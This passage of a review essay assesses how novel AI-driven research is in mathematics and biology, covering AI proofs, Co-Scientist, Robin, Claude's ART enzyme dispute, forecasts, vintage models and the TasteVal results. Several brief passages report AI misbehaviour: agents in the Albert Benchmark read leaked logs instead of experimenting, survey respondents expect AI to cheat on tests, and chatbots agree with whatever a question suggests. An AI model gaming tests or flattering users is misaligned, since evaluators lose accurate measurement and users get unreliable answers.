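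This is Weitzman's model of growth applied to mathematics. Once proofs are plentiful, progress depends on how fast people can process them. Tao assumes in his remedy that people will do the processing. He calls AI's record at exposition "decidedly mixed" because it dwells on trivial points and hurries past interesting ones. In *If math is more than proof*, a guest post on Tao's blog, Sanderson (2026) makes the more specific proposal that universities give academic credit for a "motivated explanation", much as they have for proofs of open problems.

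AI already speeds up one part of digesting a proof, finding its errors. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. About ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean, found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole proof depends on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

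### Solving problems and posing them

People posed every problem in the table above, some more than a century ago. The results are strong evidence that AI systems can answer hard questions, but weaker evidence about whether they would ask the new questions that a new research direction usually needs.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November removed one reason to doubt even the first kind of ability, which was that AI companies might be choosing famous problems that happened to be easy for AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that this explanation no longer works because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the great test. A week before the proof, forecasters still expected a solution around 2035.

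P versus NP is the obvious next test, but Fortnow doubts that AI will solve it. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he argues that a proof would have to show that every possible fast method fails, including every possible setting of a neural network, and that no good approach to this exists. He compares language models working on it to cavemen cooperating to reach the moon. He thinks the proof of VP ≠ VNP doesn't help enough, because additions and multiplications may be much weaker than general computation. A reader replied that people might once have said the same about the Kepler conjecture, which mathematicians eventually proved even though it concerns every possible way of stacking spheres. If Fortnow is right that no good approach exists, a proof would require new concepts, so it would be much better evidence of conceptual novelty than another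 clever combination of known ideas.

Solving a hard problem already involves posing some smaller ones, because someone has to decide which intermediate statements are worth proving and which objects are worth defining. Claude's suggestion to make the chain √*X* lifts long is a contribution of this kind. Such choices can be judged by whether they help solve the original problem, but a new conjecture has no such test. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct but not that a question was worth asking, so training that rewards correct answers can't reward asking good questions.

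No specialist who has written about these results credits an AI system with a freestanding definition, conjecture or theory that other mathematicians have taken up. This may change quickly, since the results are only weeks old and AI companies have mostly given their models known problems. Tang and Yang's agents also seldom produced new questions, but people had chosen what the agents read.

Pavel Etingof of MIT, who has consulted for Anthropic since July, and his colleague Slava Gerovitch expect AI to help indirectly with posing problems, by "enlarging the space in which new questions can be asked". So far people have posed most of the questions. After the unit distance disproof, for example, it was mathematicians who turned to the sum-product conjecture. A more direct test would be to have AI systems and mathematicians each propose open questions in the same area, hide who proposed which,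 and count a few years later how many from each group had led to further work.

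## AI-generated hypotheses in biology and medicine

Biologists seldom have an easy way to tell whether a hypothesis from an AI system is both right and new. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof written in Lean, and specialists usually know which famous problems are open.

A new hypothesis about a cell or a disease may be wrong, and testing it can take years. In 1986, Swanson linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome by reading alone. In 1989, a small controlled trial found that fish oil delayed the onset of symptoms in people whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease.

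Biologists also hold back results while they finish experiments, apply for patents or write dissertations, and no literature search can find this work. Gupta and Pruthi could trace some AI research documents to their sources because those sources had been published.

Proposals to use an old drug for a new disease are also hard to assess for novelty, because it is easy to be the first to pair a particular drug with a particular disease. If there were 2,000 approved drugs and 5,000 diseases, they would make 10 million pairs. Most would appear in no paper, so a pair picked at random would probably count as a new proposal. Judging how new it is requires checking whether anyone has suggested a similar drug for that disease, or the same drug for a similar disease.

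### How a piece of DNA crosses between species

Google's Co-Scientist is a team of AI agents, built on Gemini models, that propose, criticize, and rewrite hypotheses and rank them in a tournament. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis et al., 2025) describes tests of the system on several biomedical problems, including one that a research group had already solved without publishing the answer.

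The problem concerned phage-inducible chromosomal islands, stretches of DNA that sit in a bacterium's chromosome and spread with the help of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage packs its DNA into a shell called a capsid and uses a tail to attach to a bacterium and inject the DNA. Most of these islands take both parts from a phage, but one family, the cf-PICIs, makes its own capsids and needs only a phage's tail. A tail can usually attach to only a few kinds of bacteria, yet biologists kept finding the same cf-PICIs in very different species.

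José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years working out why the same genetic island appears in different bacterial species. Its capsids leave the cell without tails and attach to phage tails outside. Those tails can come from phages that infect different species, so the island can enter those species too. The group had confirmed this in the laboratory before putting the question to Co-Scientist.

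The system was instructed to propose "a specific and novel molecular mechanism" and to explain why cf-PICIs spread between species so much more easily than other islands. After two days, it returned a ranked list with the group's own mechanism at the top. Penadés told the BBC that he had emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and the company said it did not.

Co-Scientist also considered other mechanisms. In one of the paper's sample outputs, an agent reviews a hypothesis that the islands travel partly by way of tails and partly inside small bubbles that bacteria shed from their outer membranes. The system ranked the correct hypothesis first among several, which is more impressive than including it somewhere in a long list.

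A single success is weaker evidence if people ran many similar tests. If 20 groups each tried the system on an unpublished result, and each had a 5% chance of a match, there would be a 64% chance of at least one match to report.

#### The earlier paper

The main objection is that much of the answer was already in print. Penadés's group had published a paper in 2023 whose title says that this family of islands "steals bacteriophage tails", and Co-Scientist had that paper to work from. At the time, the group thought an island could use only the tails of a phage infecting the same cell, but they later discovered that capsids can pick up tails outside the cell. *New Scientist* suggested in March 2025 that the system might have reached the right answer because it missed this apparent limitation, which had held the researchers back.

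Penadés agreed that everything had been published, but said it was in separate pieces that the system put together. By his account, the hypothesis is a recombination, like most inventions.

The question also contained a good hint, in Gowers's sense. The cf-PICIs differ from other islands mainly in making their own capsids and borrowing only tails, so asking why they alone spread so widely soon leads to thinking about tails. The remaining step was to drop the assumption that the tail had to come from the same cell. A human outsider might have dropped it too, through the "useful ignorance" that sociologists have described. We can't tell from one case whether the system considered and rejected the assumption or never considered it.

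Because the experimenters chose a question they had already answered, a match could only show that the system can reach an idea people have already had. The other hypotheses on the list are better evidence of novelty. Penadés told the BBC that his group had never thought of one of them and was now working on it. *A Human-AI Theorem Connecting Spontaneous and Field-Induced Mechanisms of Collective Behavior* (2026), a physics paper that compares several kinds of AI discovery, likewise credits the additional hypotheses with opening new research directions. However, a hypothesis that a laboratory finds worth pursuing may still turn out to be false.

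Co-Scientist also proposed drugs to treat liver scarring, but Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics told *New Scientist* that all of them were already well established as drugs that reduce scarring.

### A glaucoma drug for macular degeneration

Dry age-related macular degeneration gradually destroys central vision. It involves the deterioration of the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells behind the eye's light-sensing cells. The epithelium's cells engulf and digest the worn-out material that the light-sensing cells shed, a process called phagocytosis.

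*Robin* (Ghareeb and Chang, 2025) describes an AI system of the same name from FutureHouse, a non-profit research organization. The system combines agents that search the literature with agents that analyse data. Given the name of a disease, it looked for a treatment. It proposed enhancing phagocytosis, suggested drugs and experiments, interpreted the results and updated its hypotheses. People did the laboratory work.

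An early round of tests identified Y-27632, a laboratory compound that blocks the enzyme rho kinase (ROCK). Robin then proposed ripasudil, a ROCK blocker that doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. Ripasudil increased phagocytosis in lab-grown retinal cells. In a follow-up experiment that Robin proposed, ABCA1, a gene for a pump that moves fats out of cells, was also more active in treated cells.

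Ghareeb and Chang state that nobody had previously proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration. This may well be true, but critics object that the claim is narrow, because researchers had already linked ROCK inhibitors, the class of drugs that includes ripasudil, with macular degeneration. In 2015, for example, Souska Zandi and colleagues reported in *Cell Reports* that a drug blocking one form of ROCK reduced abnormal blood vessel growth, a characteristic of the wet form of the disease, in the eyes of mice. Other laboratories had used ROCK inhibitors to help retinal pigment cells grow. A specialist who knew this work would probably have found ripasudil a sensible and not very surprising suggestion.

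Robin, however, proposed the drug to improve the clean-up of waste, whereas Zandi and colleagues were studying immune cells and blood vessels. Using a familiar type of drug for a new reason can be an advance if the reason is correct. The proposal's novelty therefore depends on whether one compares the drug, the type of drug or the mechanism with earlier work. The same difficulty arises in counting how many new drugs merely recombine old parts.

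Some of the language also overstates the evidence. Ghareeb and Chang's abstract calls ripasudil both a "novel treatment" and a "promising therapeutic candidate". Only the second description fits an experiment on cells, which cannot show whether a drug preserves sight in a disease that develops over years. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), which proposes a framework for matching claims to evidence, warns that systems such as Robin and Co-Scientist produce hypotheses ready for laboratory testing, and that readers can mistake this readiness for a broader discovery.

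### Repeats in the DNA of phages

The third case is a dispute over who found something first. On September 23, 2026, Anthropic reported that agents running its Claude model had found a previously unknown enzyme system in the DNA of phages. The enzyme is a reverse transcriptase, a type of enzyme that copies RNA into DNA and has been known since 1970. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), says that Claude worked "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

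*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how a team asked AI agents to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. After that one brief, the agents worked without human input for 21.5 hours, over 949 sessions. One agent planned and ran each task while another reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks. They recovered about 200,000 reverse transcriptase clusters, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to review.

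The discovery came from a side investigation, when an agent reading the raw DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before reporting the pattern, it worked out the number of repeats, looked for similar systems and checked earlier publications. This fits King's point that AI systems don't get tired, since few biologists would want to read that much raw DNA on the chance of noticing something odd.

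Anthropic calls the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene next to it and a row of 3 to 21 evenly spaced repeats. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), earlier studies had identified the enzyme, and Anthropic claims the repeats and the partner gene as new. The layout resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. In CRISPR, the DNA between the repeats stores guides that direct an enzyme to its target. ART has none of the *cas* genes that accompany CRISPR.

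Anthropic's scientists found that the row of repeats produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data from one phage, these made up as much as 8% of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection. A virus is unlikely to make that much useless RNA, but ART's function is still unknown, and the scientists have not yet shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs.

The history of CRISPR shows how much work may remain after a discovery like this one. Japanese researchers noticed its repeats in 1987, but biologists did not demonstrate that it protects bacteria against phages until 2007, or turn it into a programmable tool for cutting DNA until 2012. A widely shared post by one biologist argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026),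 which summarizes a report in *MIT Technology Review*, says that the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) is more favourable, calling the work a major advance because the AI did it mostly on its own.

#### "Essentially the same finding"

Soon after the announcement, the biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre said he and his team at the University of Copenhagen had been studying ART for four years. They had not published their findings. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026), a Turkish summary of a *New York Times* story, reports that the team had used Anthropic's models regularly for the past three years and had given the models important findings about the enzyme. According to Recul, Mestre's private Claude account held drafts of his dissertation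 and analyses of these systems. Mestre told CNN that the two results were "essentially the same finding".

Mestre says he can't demonstrate that Anthropic deliberately took his work, and he doesn't accuse it of doing so. He thinks it more plausible that earlier scientific knowledge and human direction contributed much more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies. He has also said he will stop using Claude.

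Anthropic replied that it knows of no earlier published work describing ART. It added that Claude did not train on users' input and that Anthropic's molecular biology team has no access to records of that input.

These statements can all be true. Mestre's findings were unpublished, so Anthropic could not have found them by searching the literature. The repeats lie in DNA databases that both groups could read, and two groups looking in the same place may well see the same thing, as Baltimore and Temin did. Claude might also have learned where to look from the surveys of bacterial reverse transcriptases and their neighboring genes that Mestre co-wrote in 2020 and 2022, which would be ordinary scholarship.

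Outsiders can't yet compare the two sets of evidence, because Mestre has not published his. If he is right, ART was new to the literature and perhaps to Claude, but someone already knew about it. Independent discovery would still show that the agents can find things that specialists consider worth years of study, but not that they find things specialists would have missed.

### Four checks on a claim of novelty

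Researchers could have settled much of the argument in these cases beforehand by doing four things.

**A dated literature search** should cover the drug, the type of drug and related diseases, and should include patents, theses and conference abstracts. A search that is too narrow can miss existing evidence, as happened with Adam, an early robot scientist that King and his colleagues built to study yeast genes. Adam formed hypotheses, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran the experiments with laboratory robots and updated its hypotheses based on the results. In 2009 King's team reported its tests of 20 hypotheses about which genes make particular enzymes. The team then searched the literature and found strong existing evidence for six of them, which Adam had missed because its database was incomplete. The team treated these six as a check that Adam's method worked, and Co-Scientist's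 match with Penadés's result is useful for the same reason.

**A record of what the system was given** would include the prompt, the documents, the tools and the training text. King's team had written Adam's background knowledge in formal logic, so they could list all of it. Nobody can do this for a large language model, and AI companies don't generally publish their training text. A partial remedy is to repeat the run without the suspected source. If Co-Scientist still proposed borrowed tails without the 2023 paper, the objection that it took the idea from that paper would be much weaker. The equivalent for ART would be a model that had certainly never seen Mestre's drafts. Anthropic says this was true of the model it used, but outsiders can't verify it.

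Researchers should say who chose the question, how many questions they tried and dropped, and who chose which answers to follow up. Anthropic has published its brief for ART, but that brief pointed the agents to a family of enzymes already known to be interesting. The biologist Ilya Finkelstein told CNN that such systems do "grunt work" very well when experts direct them, and pointed out that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Such guidance affects how much we should expect from the same system without those experts, though it doesn't make a finding less new. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London gives the agents more credit, because one of them took a broad instruction and used its own judgement about what mattered in the data.

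A test of a hypothesis should be able to prove it wrong, and it should match the claim. Finding that a phage makes certain RNAs is evidence that the repeats are active, but doesn't show that ART edits genes. Finding that ripasudil increases phagocytosis in a dish is evidence that it has the intended effect on cells, but doesn't show that the drug treats a disease.

| Check | Co-Scientist on cf-PICIs | Robin on ripasudil | Claude on ART |
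|---|---|---|---|
| Dated literature search | Partly: the full mechanism was unpublished, but a 2023 paper contained much of it | Partly: the claim covers the drug but not the type of drug | Partly: the agents searched the literature, which did not include Mestre's work |
| Record of what the system was given | Mostly: the question is public and the key earlier paper is known | Mostly: the starting point and the steps are public | Partly: the brief is public, but outsiders can't check the training text |
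| Account of human guidance | Passes: Penadés's group chose the question and already knew the answer | Mostly: people ran the experiments and Robin did the analysis | Disputed |
| Test of the idea | Passes: the group had already done the experiments | Partly: tests on cells only | Not yet for its function; the RNAs exist |

Co-Scientist does best in the table largely because people had already thought of the idea and tested it, so the idea was not new. A better test would have the system propose answers to a question that nobody has solved. Researchers would deposit a dated copy of every proposal before any laboratory work, and later report failures as well as successes. The hypothesis that Penadés's group had not thought of offers something close to this test. If experiments confirm it and a search finds no earlier proposal, it would be better evidence of novelty than the widely reported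 match.

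## Forecasts, and tests on models given only past knowledge

If researchers deposit an AI system's proposals before anyone tests them, nobody can later count only the successes. Forecasts of original AI research also need to be recorded in advance and counted in full, and several are now old enough to score.

### Predictions that have come due

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields could arrive as early as 2026. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, disagreed a few months later in a blog post called "The Einstein AI Model". He argued that breakthroughs come from people who question what they were taught, as Copernicus did. According to Fortune (2025), Wolf expected "yes-men on servers", agreeable systems that would seldom challenge an assumption. He thought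 the hard part of science was asking original questions, which he compared to inventing Go rather than playing it well.

Wolf was too pessimistic about AI challenging accepted assumptions. In 2026, AI systems disproved the unit distance conjecture and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, both of which most specialists had believed. But giving a model an open conjecture already invites it to look for a disproof, and Wolf was talking about doubting something nobody had asked about. His view has held up better there, though models have mostly worked on problems people gave them and so have had few chances to prove him wrong.

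In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that 2026 would probably bring systems able to come up with novel insights. This came true on any ordinary reading. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls the unit distance disproof both innovative and influential. But the prediction was easy to fulfil, because AlphaEvolve had found a new way to multiply matrices a month before the essay, and one could reasonably call that a novel insight too.

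Gowers made a stronger forecast in May 2026, in the commentary he wrote for Alon and colleagues. He bet that AI would soon solve problems in ways that would be hard to explain away. The unit distance disproof was a counterexample, so one could still attribute it to luck.

At first the results were consistent with that explanation. By September, OpenAI had announced solutions to ten open problems, including the first example of a non-sofic group (an infinite algebraic structure that finite ones cannot approximate). Another result showed that a certain Ramsey number, which measures how large a network can get before some pattern becomes unavoidable, grows faster than exponentially. Gowers had not necessarily expected to see that problem solved in his lifetime. But The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* reports his observation that almost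 all the celebrated results were counterexamples. He included the non-sofic group, the Ramsey result, the unit distance disproof and a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about polynomials.

The autumn's proofs are much harder to explain away, because VP ≠ VNP and the Riemann hypothesis are both claims that something never happens, so there was no example for a program to stumble on. A mathematician did supply the plan for the Riemann proof, but people contributed little to the proofs of VP ≠ VNP beyond posing the question. Gowers has won his bet, after about six months. But his bet was about difficulty, and a difficult proof need not introduce a new kind of idea. Aaronson has remarked that the VP ≠ VNP proofs rely on a very old trick.

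People who extrapolated the trend in the difficulty of problems AI could solve did better than those who judged each famous problem separately. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* argued in May that the unit distance disproof was not a radical break, since language models had gone from struggling with arithmetic to excelling at school competitions within about three years. Forecasters on the Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, were wrong by about nine years. There is no comparable trend line for novelty, because nobody has measured it consistently across several generations of models.

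### What surveys ask

No large survey of researchers or forecasters seems to have asked when AI will produce unusually novel research. The biggest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), asked 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences or journals when unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. That question includes research but does not distinguish AI that does ordinary research cheaply from AI that opens new directions.

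One question that came closer listed traits that the most advanced AI systems might have in 2043. About 82% of respondents thought such systems would be likely or very likely to find unexpected ways to achieve goals. Cheating on a test would also count, so this result is only weak evidence about science. Bao and colleagues did ask thousands of scientists about novelty, but the scientists were rating existing hypotheses.

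A useful forecasting question would be about an event that outsiders could check. For example, forecasters could estimate the chance that, by the end of 2028, at least three independent research groups will have published work on a research question that an AI system was the first to pose.

### Hassabis's test

Forecasts of this kind take years to resolve. Hassabis has instead proposed training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911, then testing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He says in The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* that a system that could do this would count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human mental abilities. heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* reports that he expects AGI in five to ten years at the earliest, which implies that he doesn't expect any system to pass the test soon.

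General relativity explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. Several of the ideas and observations behind it had been published by 1911. Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and realized two years later that a person in free fall feels no gravity. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces in the 19th century, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. The model would have to connect these and then find the right equations, which took Einstein several years and help from the mathematician Marcel Grossmann.

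In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Hassabis's company, gives a reason to expect failure. He divides discovery into induction (finding patterns in data), deduction (working out what follows from given assumptions) and abduction (coming up with a new explanation). He argues that AI has mastered induction, is quickly mastering deduction and has no mechanism for abduction. Few observations pointed towards general relativity when Einstein began, so a system that only finds patterns would have had little evidence to work with.

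Language models can do simple abduction, such as matching symptoms to a disease. Zahavy grants this, according to the technology news site The Decoder, but says the difficult kind is inventing a cause that no existing text describes. The proofs of 2026 don't refute him, because a proof is mostly deduction, but they weaken his case a little. Finding a long proof involves guessing which objects to build, and Claude's chain of theta lifts was a good guess of that kind.

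He also concedes that a language model could probably derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions. The result of Hassabis's test therefore depends heavily on what the experimenters put in the question. Asking a model with a 1911 knowledge cutoff whether gravity might be a property of curved space gives away most of the answer. By Gowers's measure, the more hints a question contains, the less the system has discovered.

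Passing the test would show that an AI system can come up with the kind of idea people value most, but not that it can find ideas people would miss, because Einstein had this idea four years after the cutoff.

### Models trained on old text

By late 2026 several groups had trained "vintage" models, which learn only from text written before a chosen date. The largest when it appeared was talkie, which has 13 billion adjustable numbers, far fewer than the leading models. It was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and legal cases (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). Levine and colleagues suggest, but do not report, testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935, Alan Turing's 1936 theory of computing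 machines or the photocopying process Chester Carlson patented in 1942.

They did test whether models with no knowledge of digital computers could learn to program. The models saw a few example programs in Python and had 100 attempts at each new problem. They did far worse than models of the same design trained on web text, though the larger models without computer knowledge did slightly better than the smaller ones. All the correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to an example. In the best case, talkie saw a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This shows that it can apply the idea of an inverse to something unfamiliar, but the program is far from an invention.

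In the late 1930s, Claude Shannon showed in his master's thesis that electric circuits correspond to the logic of George Boole, a 19th-century mathematician, and this became a foundation of computing. In *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*, the writer Robin Sloan (2026) asked the model talkie whether there might be any correspondence between electric circuits and Boole's logic. It answered "I think not" and added that logic cannot be illustrated with electricity.

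Sloan's question contained almost the whole insight, but the model still rejected it. He points out that the test was unfair because talkie wasn't trained in long reasoning. A yes would also have been weak evidence, because chatbots often agree with whatever a question suggests. A better test would put the circuits-and-logic pair among twenty false pairs and check whether the model picked it out. Sloan thinks Shannon's discovery is a more sensible target than Einstein's because it joins two existing things. That makes it a test of surprising recombination, the kind of novelty AI systems have shown most often so far.

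#### Later knowledge leaks in

The test is invalid if the model's training data included the discovery. Levine and colleagues built a program to remove documents containing anachronisms, but an earlier version of talkie could still describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and name the laws he signed. The larger version can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. The program misses documents with a wrong date and old books with a modern introduction. Later knowledge can also enter when a model is trained to hold a conversation, because Levine and colleagues used two Claude models for this training, one to rate talkie's answers and the other to chat with it.

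Developers look for leaks by measuring how surprising a model finds descriptions of events from different years. The usual measure is the number of bits of surprisal per byte of text:

$$\text{BPB} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_t \log_2 p_t$$

Here *p<sub>t</sub>* is the probability the model gave to token *t* and *B* is the length of the text in bytes. A 100-byte description that scores 1.0 has a probability of 2<sup>−100</sup>, and one that scores 1.5 has a probability of 2<sup>−150</sup>. For talkie, the score rises after 1930, especially for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) applies the measure to 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, using TypewriterLM and other historical models. The models' scores begin to rise around their cutoff dates and are higher afterwards.

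A rise like this doesn't prove that the cutoff is clean. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese whose training text ends in 1840, and tests it on histories that narrate events year by year. The model's surprise rose for later years, but so did that of other models trained on old text, including one whose training collection contained a history used in the test. Perhaps the later chapters describe less familiar things. An average over thousands of events also can't show whether one particular discovery leaked into the training text. Researchers would have to search that text for it.

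#### Too little text, badly copied

Much less old text exists than modern text, and computers have to read it from scanned pages. Levine and colleagues found that, with the same amount of computing, training on ordinary scans gave only 30% of the performance of training on versions typed by people. Automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer scanning programs make fewer mistakes but sometimes insert modern facts.

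They estimate that they can collect over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Moving the cutoff back from 1930 to 1911 leaves even less text. The models that produced the 2026 proofs are far stronger than such a model and were trained at length on problems whose answers can be checked. A vintage model that fails to find general relativity may therefore fail because it is weak, and a modern model of the same strength would presumably fail at comparable problems too. For some years at least, a failure on Hassabis's test will be almost no evidence of what the strongest AI systems can do.

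### Testing modern models on later papers

*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling a strong modern model to ignore everything after a certain date does not reliably keep it from using later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly related to the question. A model trained on the outcome of a scientific dispute will probably favor the winning side's arguments.

Another approach is to test a model on papers published after its real cutoff, the date its training text ends. *PreScience* (2026) asks models to predict what new papers will contribute and compares their average scores in the month before and the month after each model's cutoff.

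| Model | Month before cutoff | Month after cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.90 | 5.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.05 | 5.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.71 | 5.60 |

The scores hardly change, so these models were not relying much on memory of the papers. *IdeaTaste* (2026) uses a similar design, comparing ideas that models develop from literature up to 2025 with papers from 2026. It includes two models whose training text ended by early 2025. The human authors may have read other 2026 work before finishing their papers, but the models could not.

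Checks for leaks can also miss some. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) counts an answer as leaked only if it contains the exact name of something released after the cutoff that the model could not have made up. This avoids flagging a method that a model worked out by itself, but it misses one that a model remembers without its name. *Reconstruction* (2026) tests whether models can recover a paper's idea from the earlier work it cites. It removes the references' venues and hides the target paper, but that paper may still have been in the training text, so the study reports results separately for papers from before and after each model's cutoff.

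As in the later-papers test of Artiles and colleagues, a model scores well on these tests by matching what people did next. A high score shows that a model can follow a field's direction, but it is no reason to expect unusual ideas. A model with a low score might still produce them.

Testing AI systems in invented worlds avoids the problem of leaked text. Researchers can write a simulation with its own laws, let an AI system run experiments in it, and see whether the system works out the laws. ARIA (2026), Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, describes such a test, called the Albert Benchmark. Information still leaked through logs from earlier runs. When these were visible, some agents tried to read them instead of experimenting.

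*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests testing whether AI systems can find simple theories in invented worlds, or when given only knowledge from before a historical cutoff. If they succeeded there but failed in present-day physics, the obstacle might be physics itself, because the remaining theories may be too complicated or impossible to test. If they failed in the invented worlds too, there would be more reason to doubt the AI.

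### Faster research is not the same as newer research

Some of the most precise measurements of AI research are of productivity, meaning how much progress is made with a given amount of time, money or computing. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently AI systems choose experiments in eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data. Each system proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate, fixed AI agent did the coding. Each run had 40 hours on one graphics processor. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules, and the best expert attempt on each task became the standard. A system that reached the expert's score in 20 hours when the expert needed 40 would have a compute multiplier of 2.

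The best system, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The multiplier of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final results doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

Jaffe and Sherburn also sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by novelty. "Tuned" submissions followed an existing recipe, "composed" ones joined published components, "modified" ones changed the structure of a component, and "invented" ones contained a component that did not exist in the literature. Most of the more efficient runs were "composed". None of the 540 submissions counted as "invented", and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs.

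But none of the human submissions was invented either. They were 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. This could be chance, because there were only about two dozen human runs. If experts invented something one time in twenty, there would still be a roughly 30% chance of seeing no example. The likelier explanation is that 40 hours on a task with a clear score favours known methods for everyone. The models look about as inventive as experts, but only in conditions where experts invented nothing. The results don't show what either would do with a year and a free choice of problem, and TasteVal doesn't test choosing problems.

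When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks this could be chance. A real drop would matter for novelty because research that opens a new direction usually lacks an agreed score. The strongest experts also began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. A system that can't tell a surprising result from noise will miss some real discoveries and report some false ones.

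When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, a forecast of when AI will surpass people, the median date for superhuman AI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation and warn that progress may slow if it comes to depend on novel ideas. Their results are only modest evidence about novelty. Faster experimenting gives more chances to find something new, but the number of discoveries is also proportional to the share of experiments that could lead to one, and TasteVal provides no evidence that this share is rising much.

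Google DeepMind measured the pace of its own progress in its safety report for *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) summarizes the finding that progress had not significantly sped up, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. An internal index of the models' capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and investment. The company's account may be changing. According to The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, told an interviewer in late November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

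A steady index is weak evidence about novelty. If AI systems had been giving Google DeepMind unusually good ideas about how to build AI, we would expect progress to accelerate eventually. But a good idea can take a year or more to affect a finished model, and an index of capabilities would not reflect a new research direction in biology or mathematics. A sharp rise in the index would also be weak evidence, because thousands of agents trying ordinary ideas more quickly could have caused it.
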